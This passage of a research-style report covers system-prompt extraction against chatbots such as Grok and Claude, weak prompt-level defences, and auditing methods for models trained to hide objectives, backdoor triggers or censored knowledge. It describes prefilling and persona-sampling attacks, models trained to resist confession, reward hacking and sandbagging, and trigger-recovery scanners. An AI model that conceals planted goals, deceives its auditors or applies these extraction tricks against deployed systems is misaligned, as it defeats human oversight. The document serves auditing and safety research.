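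The experts should also examine the base model (the model before post-training), because chat training can hide memorisation. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* recommends testing both the base model and the finished system. Showing that a base model reproduces a book does not prove that the public product does, so a claimant who alleges that users received copies needs to test the product or examine records of its output.

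Plaintiffs get discovery only after bringing a plausible claim, and black-box extraction is one of the few ways to gather evidence for that claim beforehand. A large newspaper may have other grounds for suing and can afford a long case. A novelist or private individual is more likely to depend on what the chatbot will reproduce, so an effective output filter could keep them from reaching discovery, where a court might order access to the weights.

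## Extracting system prompts to check what companies say

An extraction attack can also recover a chatbot's system prompt, which contains the instructions the company gives it. The prompt sets the model's tone, lists subjects to avoid, describes the tools the model can use and sometimes specifies which sources to trust. A company can edit the prompt without retraining the model, so it can quickly change how the chatbot answers questions about a subject.

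An extracted system prompt is also better evidence of a company's intentions than the chatbot's answers. If a chatbot never mentions criticism of its maker, the cause may be its training data, but a written instruction to leave the criticism out shows that someone at the company wanted that result. Ofonagoro (2026) reported such an instruction in *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints*.

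### Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump

In 2025 users found a similar instruction in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 23 February, a user posting as Wyatt Walls on the social network X shared part of Grok 3's prompt, which included the line "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." According to Walls's post, which the Latin Times reproduced, the line came from the part of the prompt about search results.

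The Decoder (2025) at first treated the finding as unconfirmed, but added later the same day that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and head of engineering, had confirmed it. Fortune (2025) reported Babuschkin's explanation that an employee who had come from OpenAI changed the prompt without asking anyone, and that xAI reversed the change once people pointed it out. He also said that Musk had no part in it. Extraction could establish that the instruction existed but could not test this explanation, because a prompt does not record who wrote or approved it.

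xAI had not tried to prevent the discovery. "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason," Babuschkin wrote, adding that users should be able to see what xAI asks Grok to do.

### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

Without Babuschkin's confirmation, outsiders would have had to decide whether Grok had made the instruction up. A model asked for its system prompt can produce a plausible one even if it has none. The simplest check is to ask again in a new conversation, where the model cannot copy its earlier answer. It also helps if other people get the same text from their own accounts, using different questions that do not suggest the answer. Two invented prompts might easily both include an instruction to be helpful, but they would be unlikely to share an oddly worded sentence about Musk and Trump. Differences are harder to interpret because a company may use several versions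 of a prompt at once.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated these checks in *Just Ask*. Their AI agent used various methods to ask 41 commercial models for their system prompts. The researchers then measured how similar in meaning each model's answers were, both when the agent repeated a method and when it switched to another. They averaged the two measurements into a consistency score and counted 0.7 or more as a success, which all 41 models reached.

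The method worked well where the researchers could compare its results with a real prompt. The text extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt that xAI had published. For one component of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the similarity was 0.94 to text that other people had recovered from the software. In tests with known prompts, consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94.

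However, some of the 41 models may have had no hidden prompt to find. The researchers reached them through APIs, the interfaces that programmers use, which may not include the prompt from a developer's consumer app. Anthropic's published prompts, for instance, do not apply to its API. Only Grok returned actual prompt text, and xAI adds prompts to some Grok models on its API. For 68% of the models, the agent recovered little more than a basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful, honest and harmless. Eleven models named the wrong developer, an error that a company is unlikely to write into its own prompt.

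A model trained to describe itself as helpful and honest will probably do so no matter how anyone asks, so it would score well on consistency even without a system prompt. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures agreement between attempts, not accuracy. Testing models known to have no system prompt would give the method's false-positive rate.

An extracted prompt can also score high on similarity and still contain a serious error. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings. A false version, in which the assistant must refuse to do this, scored 96.7 out of 100 on one common similarity measure, while a correct paraphrase scored only 86.5. An auditor who wants to know whether a company gave a particular instruction therefore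 needs the exact sentence. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the attacker's goal as recovering the prompt verbatim, with nothing added.

A model may output an accurate copy of a system prompt that it found somewhere other than in its own instructions. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a version available only on a $300-a-month plan, refused to show its prompt. Another user then obtained some prompt text from it. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that the model could have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching the web. The apparent refusal may also have been a fault in how the website displayed the text. Publishing a prompt therefore lets testers check their extractions against it, but a model with web access can copy the published text.

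### South Africa and the decision to publish

On 14 May 2025, Grok's replies on X began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The Star's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025) notes that the South African government says there is no evidence of persecution. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), Grok's replies included the claim that its creators had instructed it to accept the genocide as real. This was weak evidence of such an instruction, since a model can generate a false explanation of its behaviour as easily as a false system prompt.

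The next day xAI confirmed that there had been an instruction. It said that someone had bypassed its review process early on 14 May and changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X, and that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The statement did not give the wording, so outsiders could not tell whether the instruction was to raise the subject everywhere or whether Grok had applied a narrower instruction too broadly. An exact extraction of the prompt from that day could have shown which.

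xAI also promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to its statement, quoted by IT-Online, the public would be able to review every change to Grok's prompt. Within two months people were using the published text to explain changes in Grok's behaviour. On 8 July Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported complaints about a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Nobody needed an extraction attack to find it.

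That same week Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. xAI blamed an update to other code, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, that had added outdated instructions to the bot. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One instruction xAI quoted described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this text did not appear in the history of the published prompts.

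Outsiders learned of the missing instruction because xAI disclosed it. A company that wanted to hide such an instruction could leave it out of both the published prompt and the apology. Willison recommends that xAI automatically update its public collection whenever it changes a prompt in the product, because its manual process was inadequate. Outsiders would still have to trust that the automatic copy was complete, or extract the prompt from the running product and compare the two.

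A complete prompt would not explain everything a model does. Later in July, xAI addressed reports that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. According to xAI, quoted in Willison (2025), no instruction caused this; the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align with the company. xAI then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. An auditor who found nothing wrong with the earlier prompt would have missed the problem.

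### What Anthropic's published prompts leave out

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models' behavior* reported that Alex Albert, the company's head of developer relations, said it would also log later changes.

In May 2025 a person who posts as Pliny extracted a prompt from Claude 4 that was longer than the published one. Willison (2025) compared the two in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*. The extracted prompt began with the same material and continued with descriptions of Claude's tools, including 6,471 tokens about web search. Copes, in *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, counted about 1,700 words in the published prompt for Claude Opus 4, so the search instructions alone were probably more than twice as long as that entire prompt.

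Some of the unpublished instructions concerned public disputes. Anthropic instructed Claude never to "apologize or admit to any copyright infringement", even if a user accused it, on the grounds that it was not a lawyer. Writers and publishers in dispute with Anthropic would obviously have been interested in that instruction, but the published prompt did not include it.

The match with the published section gives limited reason to trust the rest of the extracted text, since a forger could copy the public part and invent a continuation. *Case Study*, a 2026 project that extracted prompts from three Claude models, also found a close match with the published text. Most of the differences were in product information and the model's knowledge cutoff date.

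The omissions can also mislead people who track changes in the published prompts. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Fable 5 told the model to give an abusive user one warning before ending the conversation. The prompt for Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, did not mention this, which could suggest that Anthropic had dropped the feature. But in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about the feature, and the model described detailed rules for ending a conversation, which it said came from a separate block of instructions.

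The same update added a long section forbidding Claude to reproduce song lyrics. Willison doubted the timing was a coincidence, because news had broken days earlier that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over lyrics. However, the search instructions Pliny had extracted in 2025 already banned reproducing lyrics. The lawsuit may explain why Anthropic expanded the rule or moved it into the core prompt, but the rule is older than the published record alone suggests.

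Anthropic's *System prompts* page says that, for current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. An extracted prompt that differs from the public one therefore does not prove deception. An instruction that contradicted the published text, or that the company had denied giving, would be more serious.

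In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public system prompts for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Users who wanted to see those prompts had to rely on extraction or leaks. The EU's code of practice for AI companies asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model. A regulator with that report could extract the prompt from the publicly available service and check whether the two match.

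### How well blocking works

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep prompts secret. Li and colleagues warn that a competitor with the prompt can copy a specialised service at almost no cost. An attacker can also search the prompt for exceptions to exploit. For example, if it permits detailed answers for teaching, the attacker can pretend to be a teacher. Jornal 24 Horas' *Prompt leaking* (2026) notes that careless developers may also put passwords or customer data in a prompt.

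The easiest defence against extraction is to tell the model not to reveal its prompt, but this does little. Zheng and colleagues gave four models known prompts and measured how similar the extracted text was to the original. They then repeated the test with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt, and again with a detailed description of extraction methods and how to respond to them.

| Model | No defence | Simple instruction | Detailed description of attacks |
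|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple instruction reduced the average similarity by 6%, and the detailed one by 18.4%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that attackers can still extract substantial information. But a score of 0.587 is hard to interpret without knowing what an invented prompt would score.

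Controlling what users can see appears to work better. Li and colleagues tested an existing attack on 150 prompts of about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens. The attack was less accurate on longer, more complex prompts. It also did worse when the software showed users only the model's final answer and hid its reasoning and tool-use records. Many AI agents now work this way. The researchers' own method, which rebuilds a prompt section by section, improved accuracy by an average of 12.5% on a chatbot and 12.2% on agents.

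El Yadini (2026), in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, describes a customer-support assistant that refused every direct question about itself but disclosed internal documents, its use of tools and its safety classifier's output when the testers changed the form of their request. It never revealed its system prompt. El Yadini concludes that the only lasting fix is to filter the assistant's output.

A filter that blocks any output resembling the system prompt would hinder auditors more than many attackers. An attacker looking for an exception to exploit can often work from a paraphrase, which the filter may let through, but an auditor needs the exact wording because a company can dismiss a paraphrase as the model's invention. If xAI had used such a filter in February 2025, Walls might have obtained only a vague statement that Grok avoided certain sources, which xAI could have denied much more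 easily.

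## Making a model reveal a secret that researchers planted

Auditors can sometimes check an extracted system prompt against a published version, but they usually have nothing to check against when they look for something a model learned to hide during training. Researchers get around this with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to hide something and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Because the first team knows the answer, the researchers can check whether the second team's findings are real and measure how often each method works.

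### Auditing games

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of reward hacking, which means seeking a high score from whatever grades its answers, even at the user's expense. They then trained it to resist attempts to make it confess. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that four teams of people investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

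The study also introduced user persona sampling, in which the tester leaves a user message unfinished and the model completes it, writing as the user instead of the Assistant. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues suspected that secrecy training applies mainly to the Assistant, so the model might reveal as the user what it would refuse to reveal as the Assistant.

A game can also measure false positives if some of the models have no planted behaviour. In the trial round of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditors had 40 person-hours to examine five models, two with a planted behaviour and three without. In the main game, the organisers also gave the harmless models distracting oddities, so that auditors could not treat every oddity as evidence of sandbagging. Sheshadri and colleagues note that auditors with only black-box access have missed some planted behaviours.

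Games between people are slow, and nobody can replay one after learning the answer. It is also hard to estimate how often a method would work from three successes out of four. Later studies therefore mostly use language models as auditors, since a model can repeat an audit thousands of times.

### Three secrets and ten ways to look for them

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted three kinds of secret.

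The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The researchers trained it on 300 conversations full of hints and 150 in which it refused to reveal the word. The word never appeared in the training data, so the model could learn it only from the hints.

One version of the User Gender model answers questions as if the user were a woman, and another as if the user were a man. When asked about daily iron intake, for example, each version gives the advice for that gender. If the user asks whether the model knows their gender, it denies knowing.

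The third model receives a hidden instruction with each question. The instruction is in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. The model follows the instruction, for instance by answering in the style of a telegram, but refuses to decode it.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and given one exchange and the output of one method. It had one guess at the word or the gender, and five at the hidden instruction. GPT-4 rated those five for similarity to the real instruction, and only the highest-rated one counted.

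Four of the methods were black-box. Besides prefilling and user persona sampling, the researchers tried many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant giving away secrets, and more random sampling. The others were white-box:

- The logit lens takes the activations from a middle layer of the model and converts them into predictions of the next token. These can include words that the model drops before it reaches its final answer.
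- Activation similarity looks for the tokens whose internal representations are closest to the activations.
- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject such as precious metals. The auditor saw either written descriptions of the active features or the tokens closest to them.
- Noise injection adds random numbers to the activations, in the hope of disrupting the concealment more than the knowledge.

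The table shows the results of demanding the secret directly in the prompts. The last column is a similarity score out of 100, not the percentage of correct guesses.

| Information given to the auditor | Access | Secret word | User's gender | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | Black-box | 1.1% | 50.5% | 13.4 |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Black-box | 1.5% | 56.1% | 18.0 |
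| More random sampling | Black-box | 1.6% | 59.8% | 23.0 |
| Prefilling | Black-box | 4.3% | 95.5% | 95.9 |
| User persona sampling | Black-box | 7.2% | 97.7% | 96.8 |
| Noise injection | White-box | 1.4% | 57.1% | 16.8 |
| Logit lens | White-box | 4.1% | 66.2% | 21.4 |
| Activation similarity | White-box | 2.8% | 57.9% | 52.2 |
| Autoencoder, descriptions | White-box | 1.4% | 87.0% | 26.3 |
| Autoencoder, tokens | White-box | 2.9% | 60.7% | 42.5 |

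The gender result is the most convincing. Any model forced to name the user's gender will give an answer, whether or not it has learned the gender. But Cywiński and colleagues averaged the results of the female and male versions, so a model that always gave the same answer would have scored 50%.

The hidden instruction is a weaker test because the secret is in the prompt. Anyone with a Base64 decoder could read it, and the researchers deliberately chose an auditor that could not decode it. The base model could decode some Base64 before they trained it. Prefilling therefore overcame a learned refusal to decode, which is easier than recovering something that exists only in the weights.

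White-box methods did much better on the Taboo model when the prompts asked for a hint instead of demanding the word. The auditor guessed the word from the hint alone 42.1% of the time, and the logit lens raised this to 84.0%. When the researchers took the same readings from the original model, which had no secret, the auditor's success fell to 19.4%, so the useful information came from training the model on the secret. A model has to use the word internally to give a hint but not to refuse a direct demand, which Cywiński and colleagues think is why the same methods found so little in the refusals.

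### Why prefilling works, and why the wording matters

A reply that begins with a chosen opening has the probability

P(opening | question) × P(rest | question, opening)

where the bar means "given". Suppose secrecy training makes a model open with "The secret is" only once in 10,000 replies, but leaves a 95% chance that it continues with the truth if it does. In ordinary use, it will almost never reveal the secret this way. A tester who writes the opening removes the first factor and gets the truth 95% of the time.

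Safety training seems to have this uneven effect. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) traces prefilling attacks to training that changes mainly the first few tokens of a reply. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) likewise argues that the easiest way for a model to learn to refuse is to learn to begin with a refusal. The 2024 study also shows that models become more resistant when training changes later tokens too, which would make prefilling less useful to auditors.

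User persona sampling avoids the Assistant's trained openings because the model writes as the user. Cywiński and colleagues call the method "black-box" in a broad sense, since they describe completing a half-written user message as a non-standard form of access. An outsider may be unable to do this through a company's ordinary interface, just as Anthropic's newer models no longer allow prefilling.

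The choice of opening made a large difference when the researchers tried ten on the User Gender model before the main test. All ten were worded as if the model was about to state the user's gender, but their success rates ranged from 44.6% to 88.0%. The best referred to the gender that the model had "concluded", and one of the worst to what its "analysis" showed. Cywiński and colleagues do not explain the gap, but some openings may lead naturally to an evasive ending. For example, a sentence about what the system's records show can easily end with "unknown".

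For the main test, the researchers used the best of the ten openings. They had chosen it on separate questions, so the 95.5% is a fair measure of that opening, but they could choose it only because they knew the answer. An auditor of a real model would not know the answer, and the average across the ten openings was 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But all ten openings for the hidden instruction scored at least 98 out of 100, perhaps because decoding a given string makes evasion harder.

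None of the ten openings worked on the Taboo model. It rarely refused to complete them, but it gave a wrong word, often "secret". The researchers suspect that training had suppressed the English token for the secret word. Asking for the word in another language had also failed, but when they combined that request with prefilling, the model revealed the word far more often. An auditor who had tried only English might have accepted the wrong word because the model appeared to be cooperating.

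### Recovering the trigger of a backdoor

In those games, the model used its secret all the time, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a model accepts a user's wrong answer only when the question begins with "Quartz ledger".

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that poisoned models leak their own triggers. Whoever plants a backdoor trains the model on examples that contain the trigger, and the model tends to memorise these examples more strongly than the rest. The Microsoft researchers therefore turned training-data extraction into a scanner. It needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger, and it works in four steps:

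1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. As in user persona sampling, the model writes a user's message, and a poisoned model often writes one from the poisoned examples.
2. It looks for strings that recur across these outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It places each candidate string in front of some ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
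4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its output enough.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For a candidate *x*, it is the average over the prompts *p* of

γ *A*(*x*, *p*) + δ *H*(*x*, *p*) + ζ *D*(*x*, *p*)

where γ, δ and ζ are weights and a lower score is more suspicious. *A* measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt, which is little for a real trigger because the model handles it almost separately. *H* is the unpredictability of the output, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. *D* is the log-probability of the answer that the model would have given without the candidate, which falls when a trigger replaces that answer with another.

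The researchers tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors (87.8%) that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of the six that made a model write insecure code. In most of the misses, the trigger either did not stand out among the leaked strings or did not reach the final ten.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. Even a low rate would matter for someone scanning a public collection. If 10 of 10,000 models had a backdoor, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 100 false alarms and only nine real finds. But the scanner also supplies the suspected trigger, so the owner of a flagged model can test whether it works.

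The scanner does not need an exact copy of the trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. One trigger recovered from the insecure-code models did not resemble the original, yet it more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

The final step requires some idea of what to look for. To flag the insecure-code models, the researchers measured how often each candidate led to insecure code. Someone who did not already suspect insecure code would have had to think of measuring it. Microsoft also acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed replies and may miss triggers that an owner planted as a fingerprint.

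Triggers that depend on meaning are harder still. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, however they phrased it. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples, so the scanner would have had little memorised text to extract.

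Haselhorst and colleagues' own method trains a second, trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. The trusted model never sees the trigger and does not learn the hidden behaviour, so the two models disagree most on prompts close to the trigger. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the disagreement on trigger prompts was about 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, against fewer than four for near misses. For a backdoor that needed two conditions at once, the figures were only about 7 and 3.7. The researchers specified by hand some groups of test prompts related to the triggers, because they would expect any large collection to include them. An auditor with a narrower collection could miss the backdoor. The researchers also tried the method on political censorship in released Chinese models.

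Other results are less encouraging. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that depend on the meaning of the input when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares a range of techniques, and its tests include a backdoor built to evade detection. Some of the techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

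### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on a much wider range of secrets. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B using either conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or invented documents that described it. Combining these two methods with two kinds of training against confessing gave 56 models.

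The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could chat with the model and use one extra tool in each configuration. After investigating, it listed ten predictions, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tool. An agent could make nine wrong predictions and still succeed, so the results measure detection but not false positives.

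The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone. Adding prefilling, user persona sampling or plain text completion, in which the model continues raw text outside any conversation, barely changed the success rate, which stayed between 34.5% and 35.0%. By contrast, prefilling had achieved 95% on two of Cywiński and colleagues' models. One likely reason for the difference is that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained their models to resist prefilled openings as well as questions. Their agent also had to discover what kind of secret it was looking for, which the earlier auditor already knew.

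The agent also used the tools badly. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never tried it, and it often prefilled words that the model would probably have written anyway. When a second model generated many varied inputs for the agent, the success rate rose to 58.0% with text completion, 53.2% with user persona sampling and 51.6% with prefilling, the three best tools in the study.

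Changing a model's persona can help reveal a planted behaviour. In one example, some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting. When it had the model write users' messages, however, the imaginary users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

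White-box tools helped less, and one of them, honesty steering, lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%. Honesty steering adds a vector to the activations to push the model towards honest answers, but the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads. A better version may avoid this problem. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports discovery rates of 83% to 91% with its own honesty steering, compared with 35% to 39% for the original tool. It tested only the models that had learned from documents, which are easier to audit.

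How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents. It succeeded on 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On that group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

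### Whether planted secrets resemble natural ones

Training a model on one narrow subject leaves unusually clear traces in its activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations before and after such training on the opening text of unrelated web pages. When a model had been trained on false facts about baking cakes, the differences showed signs of baking even on these pages. An agent that could see the differences identified the broad subject of the training more than twice as well as an agent that could only chat with the model, and identified specific details over 30 times better.

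A tendency that develops gradually during ordinary training may leave no such trace, so white-box tools could look better in games than in practice. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the effect. In an early draft of the study by Cywiński and colleagues, white-box methods were unrealistically effective on the Taboo model, so they retrained it with ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret material. The results in the table come from the retrained version.

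Narrow training can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined two published collections of models with planted behaviours and found that training had damaged many of them. In one collection, the models' conversational ability had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. The logit lens tended to work better on the less damaged models. Testing a tool on damaged models could therefore lead auditors to reject it even though it would work on undamaged ones.

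Some models rarely show the behaviour planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Sheshadri and colleagues based their main results on the Llama versions, which all showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama model. But anyone who uses the Qwen versions without screening them may blame an auditor for missing a behaviour that the model rarely shows.

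Researchers also train models to conceal planted secrets. A bias that a model picks up by accident may not come with this training, and a simple question could then expose it more easily than the games suggest. But in a real audit, nobody will have told the auditor that the bias exists, and the model may have no secret at all. Cywiński and colleagues' auditor was told that it was looking for a word, a gender or an instruction, and AuditBench's agent was told that there was something to find.

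## Testing honesty on models trained to censor

Some released models conceal things that no researcher planted. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same political requests, changing only the country. The Chinese-developed models refused requests about China much more often than requests about foreign or fictional places. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the people were peacefully supporting the government.

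Several of these models have published weights, and anyone can check what they leave out against the public record. They also occasionally answer truthfully. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, usually gives a false account of how China treats the Uyghurs but sometimes gives an accurate one, so it must have learned the facts. An auditor can therefore use these models to measure how well a method brings out concealed knowledge, without training a model to conceal it.

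### Ninety questions and their answers

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test. The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Tibet, Falun Gong and the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Qwen3-32B answered all 960 questions five times, and GPT-4.1 rated each answer's accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average ratings, limiting how many came from any one subject. They used 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test.

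A refusal counted as 50, so questions the model answered falsely ranked below those it always refused. The test therefore consists mainly of questions the model answered falsely. False answers are harder for an auditor to deal with than refusals, because a refusal at least shows that the model is withholding something. Because the questions were selected this way, the results do not measure how often Qwen misleads people about China in general.

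To establish the correct answers, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini each question 20 times and had GPT-5.2 split the replies into individual facts. They merged duplicates, dropped any fact that appeared fewer than three times and had Gemini 3 Flash check the rest. This left more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For example, one fact for a question about why police detained the dissident Liu Xiaobo in 2008 is that he helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms.

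The researchers tested Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, collecting ten replies to each question. Gemini 3 Flash identified refusals, gave each of the other replies an honesty score from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and recorded whether the reply stated, omitted or contradicted each fact. For the "chat" scores, the researchers treated each reply separately, as a user would see it. For the "interrogation" scores, they pooled all ten replies and counted a fact as revealed if more replies stated it than contradicted it.

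### Getting round the censorship or asking for honesty

Some methods try to get around the suppression, including user persona sampling and prefilling the response with the question rephrased as the start of an answer. Another method drops the chat format and has the model continue a document in which an unbiased AI is about to speak. The researchers also tested public versions of the models that other developers had modified by removing the refusal direction, the pattern of activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

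Other methods promote honesty. The simplest is a system prompt instructing the model to be honest. Honesty training uses conversations unrelated to Chinese politics, in which an assistant is asked whether its last answer was honest and replies truthfully. For steering, the researchers derived a vector from pairs of conversations. The assistant makes the same statement in both, but the user has asked for accurate information in one and false information in the other. The researchers also tried filling the prompt with 16 general questions that the model had already answered correctly.

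The table gives the chat results. A false reply is one that contradicts at least one reference fact.

| Method | Aim | Honesty score, 32B | False replies, 32B | Honesty score, 8B | False replies, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | None | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Prefilling | Get round suppression | 53.4 | 29.0% | 23.1 | 48.3% |
| User persona sampling | Get round suppression | 37.9 | 40.6% | 15.5 | 14.9% |
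| No chat format | Get round suppression | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
| Refusal direction removed | Get round suppression | 55.2 | 23.4% | 26.1 | 57.8% |
| System prompt | Promote honesty | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| Honesty training | Promote honesty | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
| Steering | Promote honesty | 59.5 | 24.8% | 25.9 | 46.4% |
| Examples of correct answers | Promote honesty | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
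| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | None | 94.0 | 3.9% | 94.0 | 3.9% |

Most methods raised the honesty score, but none eliminated false replies. Removing the refusal direction from the smaller model cut its refusals from 17.6% to 0.6% but raised the share of false replies by about 12 percentage points. The system prompt instead doubled this model's refusals to 35.4%.

User persona sampling revealed the user's gender almost 98% of the time in Cywiński and colleagues' game with planted secrets, but here it did worse than an ordinary question. Qwen3-32B usually finished the user's message and then wrote a censored reply. The smaller model tended to stop after a few words, which explains its low rate of false replies. A method that works on a planted secret may therefore fail on a model that a company has trained to censor.

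It is hard to tell whether the methods in the second group work by promoting honesty. Filling the prompt with unrelated chat also raised Qwen3-32B's honesty score, so the examples may work mainly by disrupting the censorship. Further training on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, helped too, but not when the researchers replaced Alpaca's answers with ones from DeepSeek, a model from another Chinese developer. The researchers suggest that the original answers may have taught the models non-Chinese values.

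In the interrogation tests, the smaller model stated 26.5% of the facts more often than it contradicted them when asked ordinary questions, and did the reverse for 43.8%, so an auditor who trusted its most frequent answer would have been wrong more often than right. Honesty training changed these figures to 73.2% and 20.2%. For Qwen3-32B, ordinary questions revealed 68.8% of the facts, and the examples raised this to 85.9%.

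Casademunt and colleagues also tried prompting with examples and prompting without the chat format on three much larger models (DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B). Over ten replies, the models revealed between 26% and 41% of the facts when asked ordinary questions, and between 67% and 92% with the two methods. The researchers suggest that the censorship training may be weak, or that even leading open-weight models may not be robust to such methods. Only the second explanation would make the methods promising for finding other kinds of concealment.

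### Models that recognise their own falsehoods

An auditor can also try to detect the false answers without changing them. Casademunt and colleagues showed each Qwen model its own earlier replies as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of its untruthful replies and 8.3% of its truthful ones, while the smaller model flagged 95.5% and 29.0%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of untruthful and truthful replies correctly classified, was 86.3% for the larger model and 83.2% for the smaller. GPT-4.1 mini scored 91.8% on the larger model's replies and 96.3% on the smaller model's.

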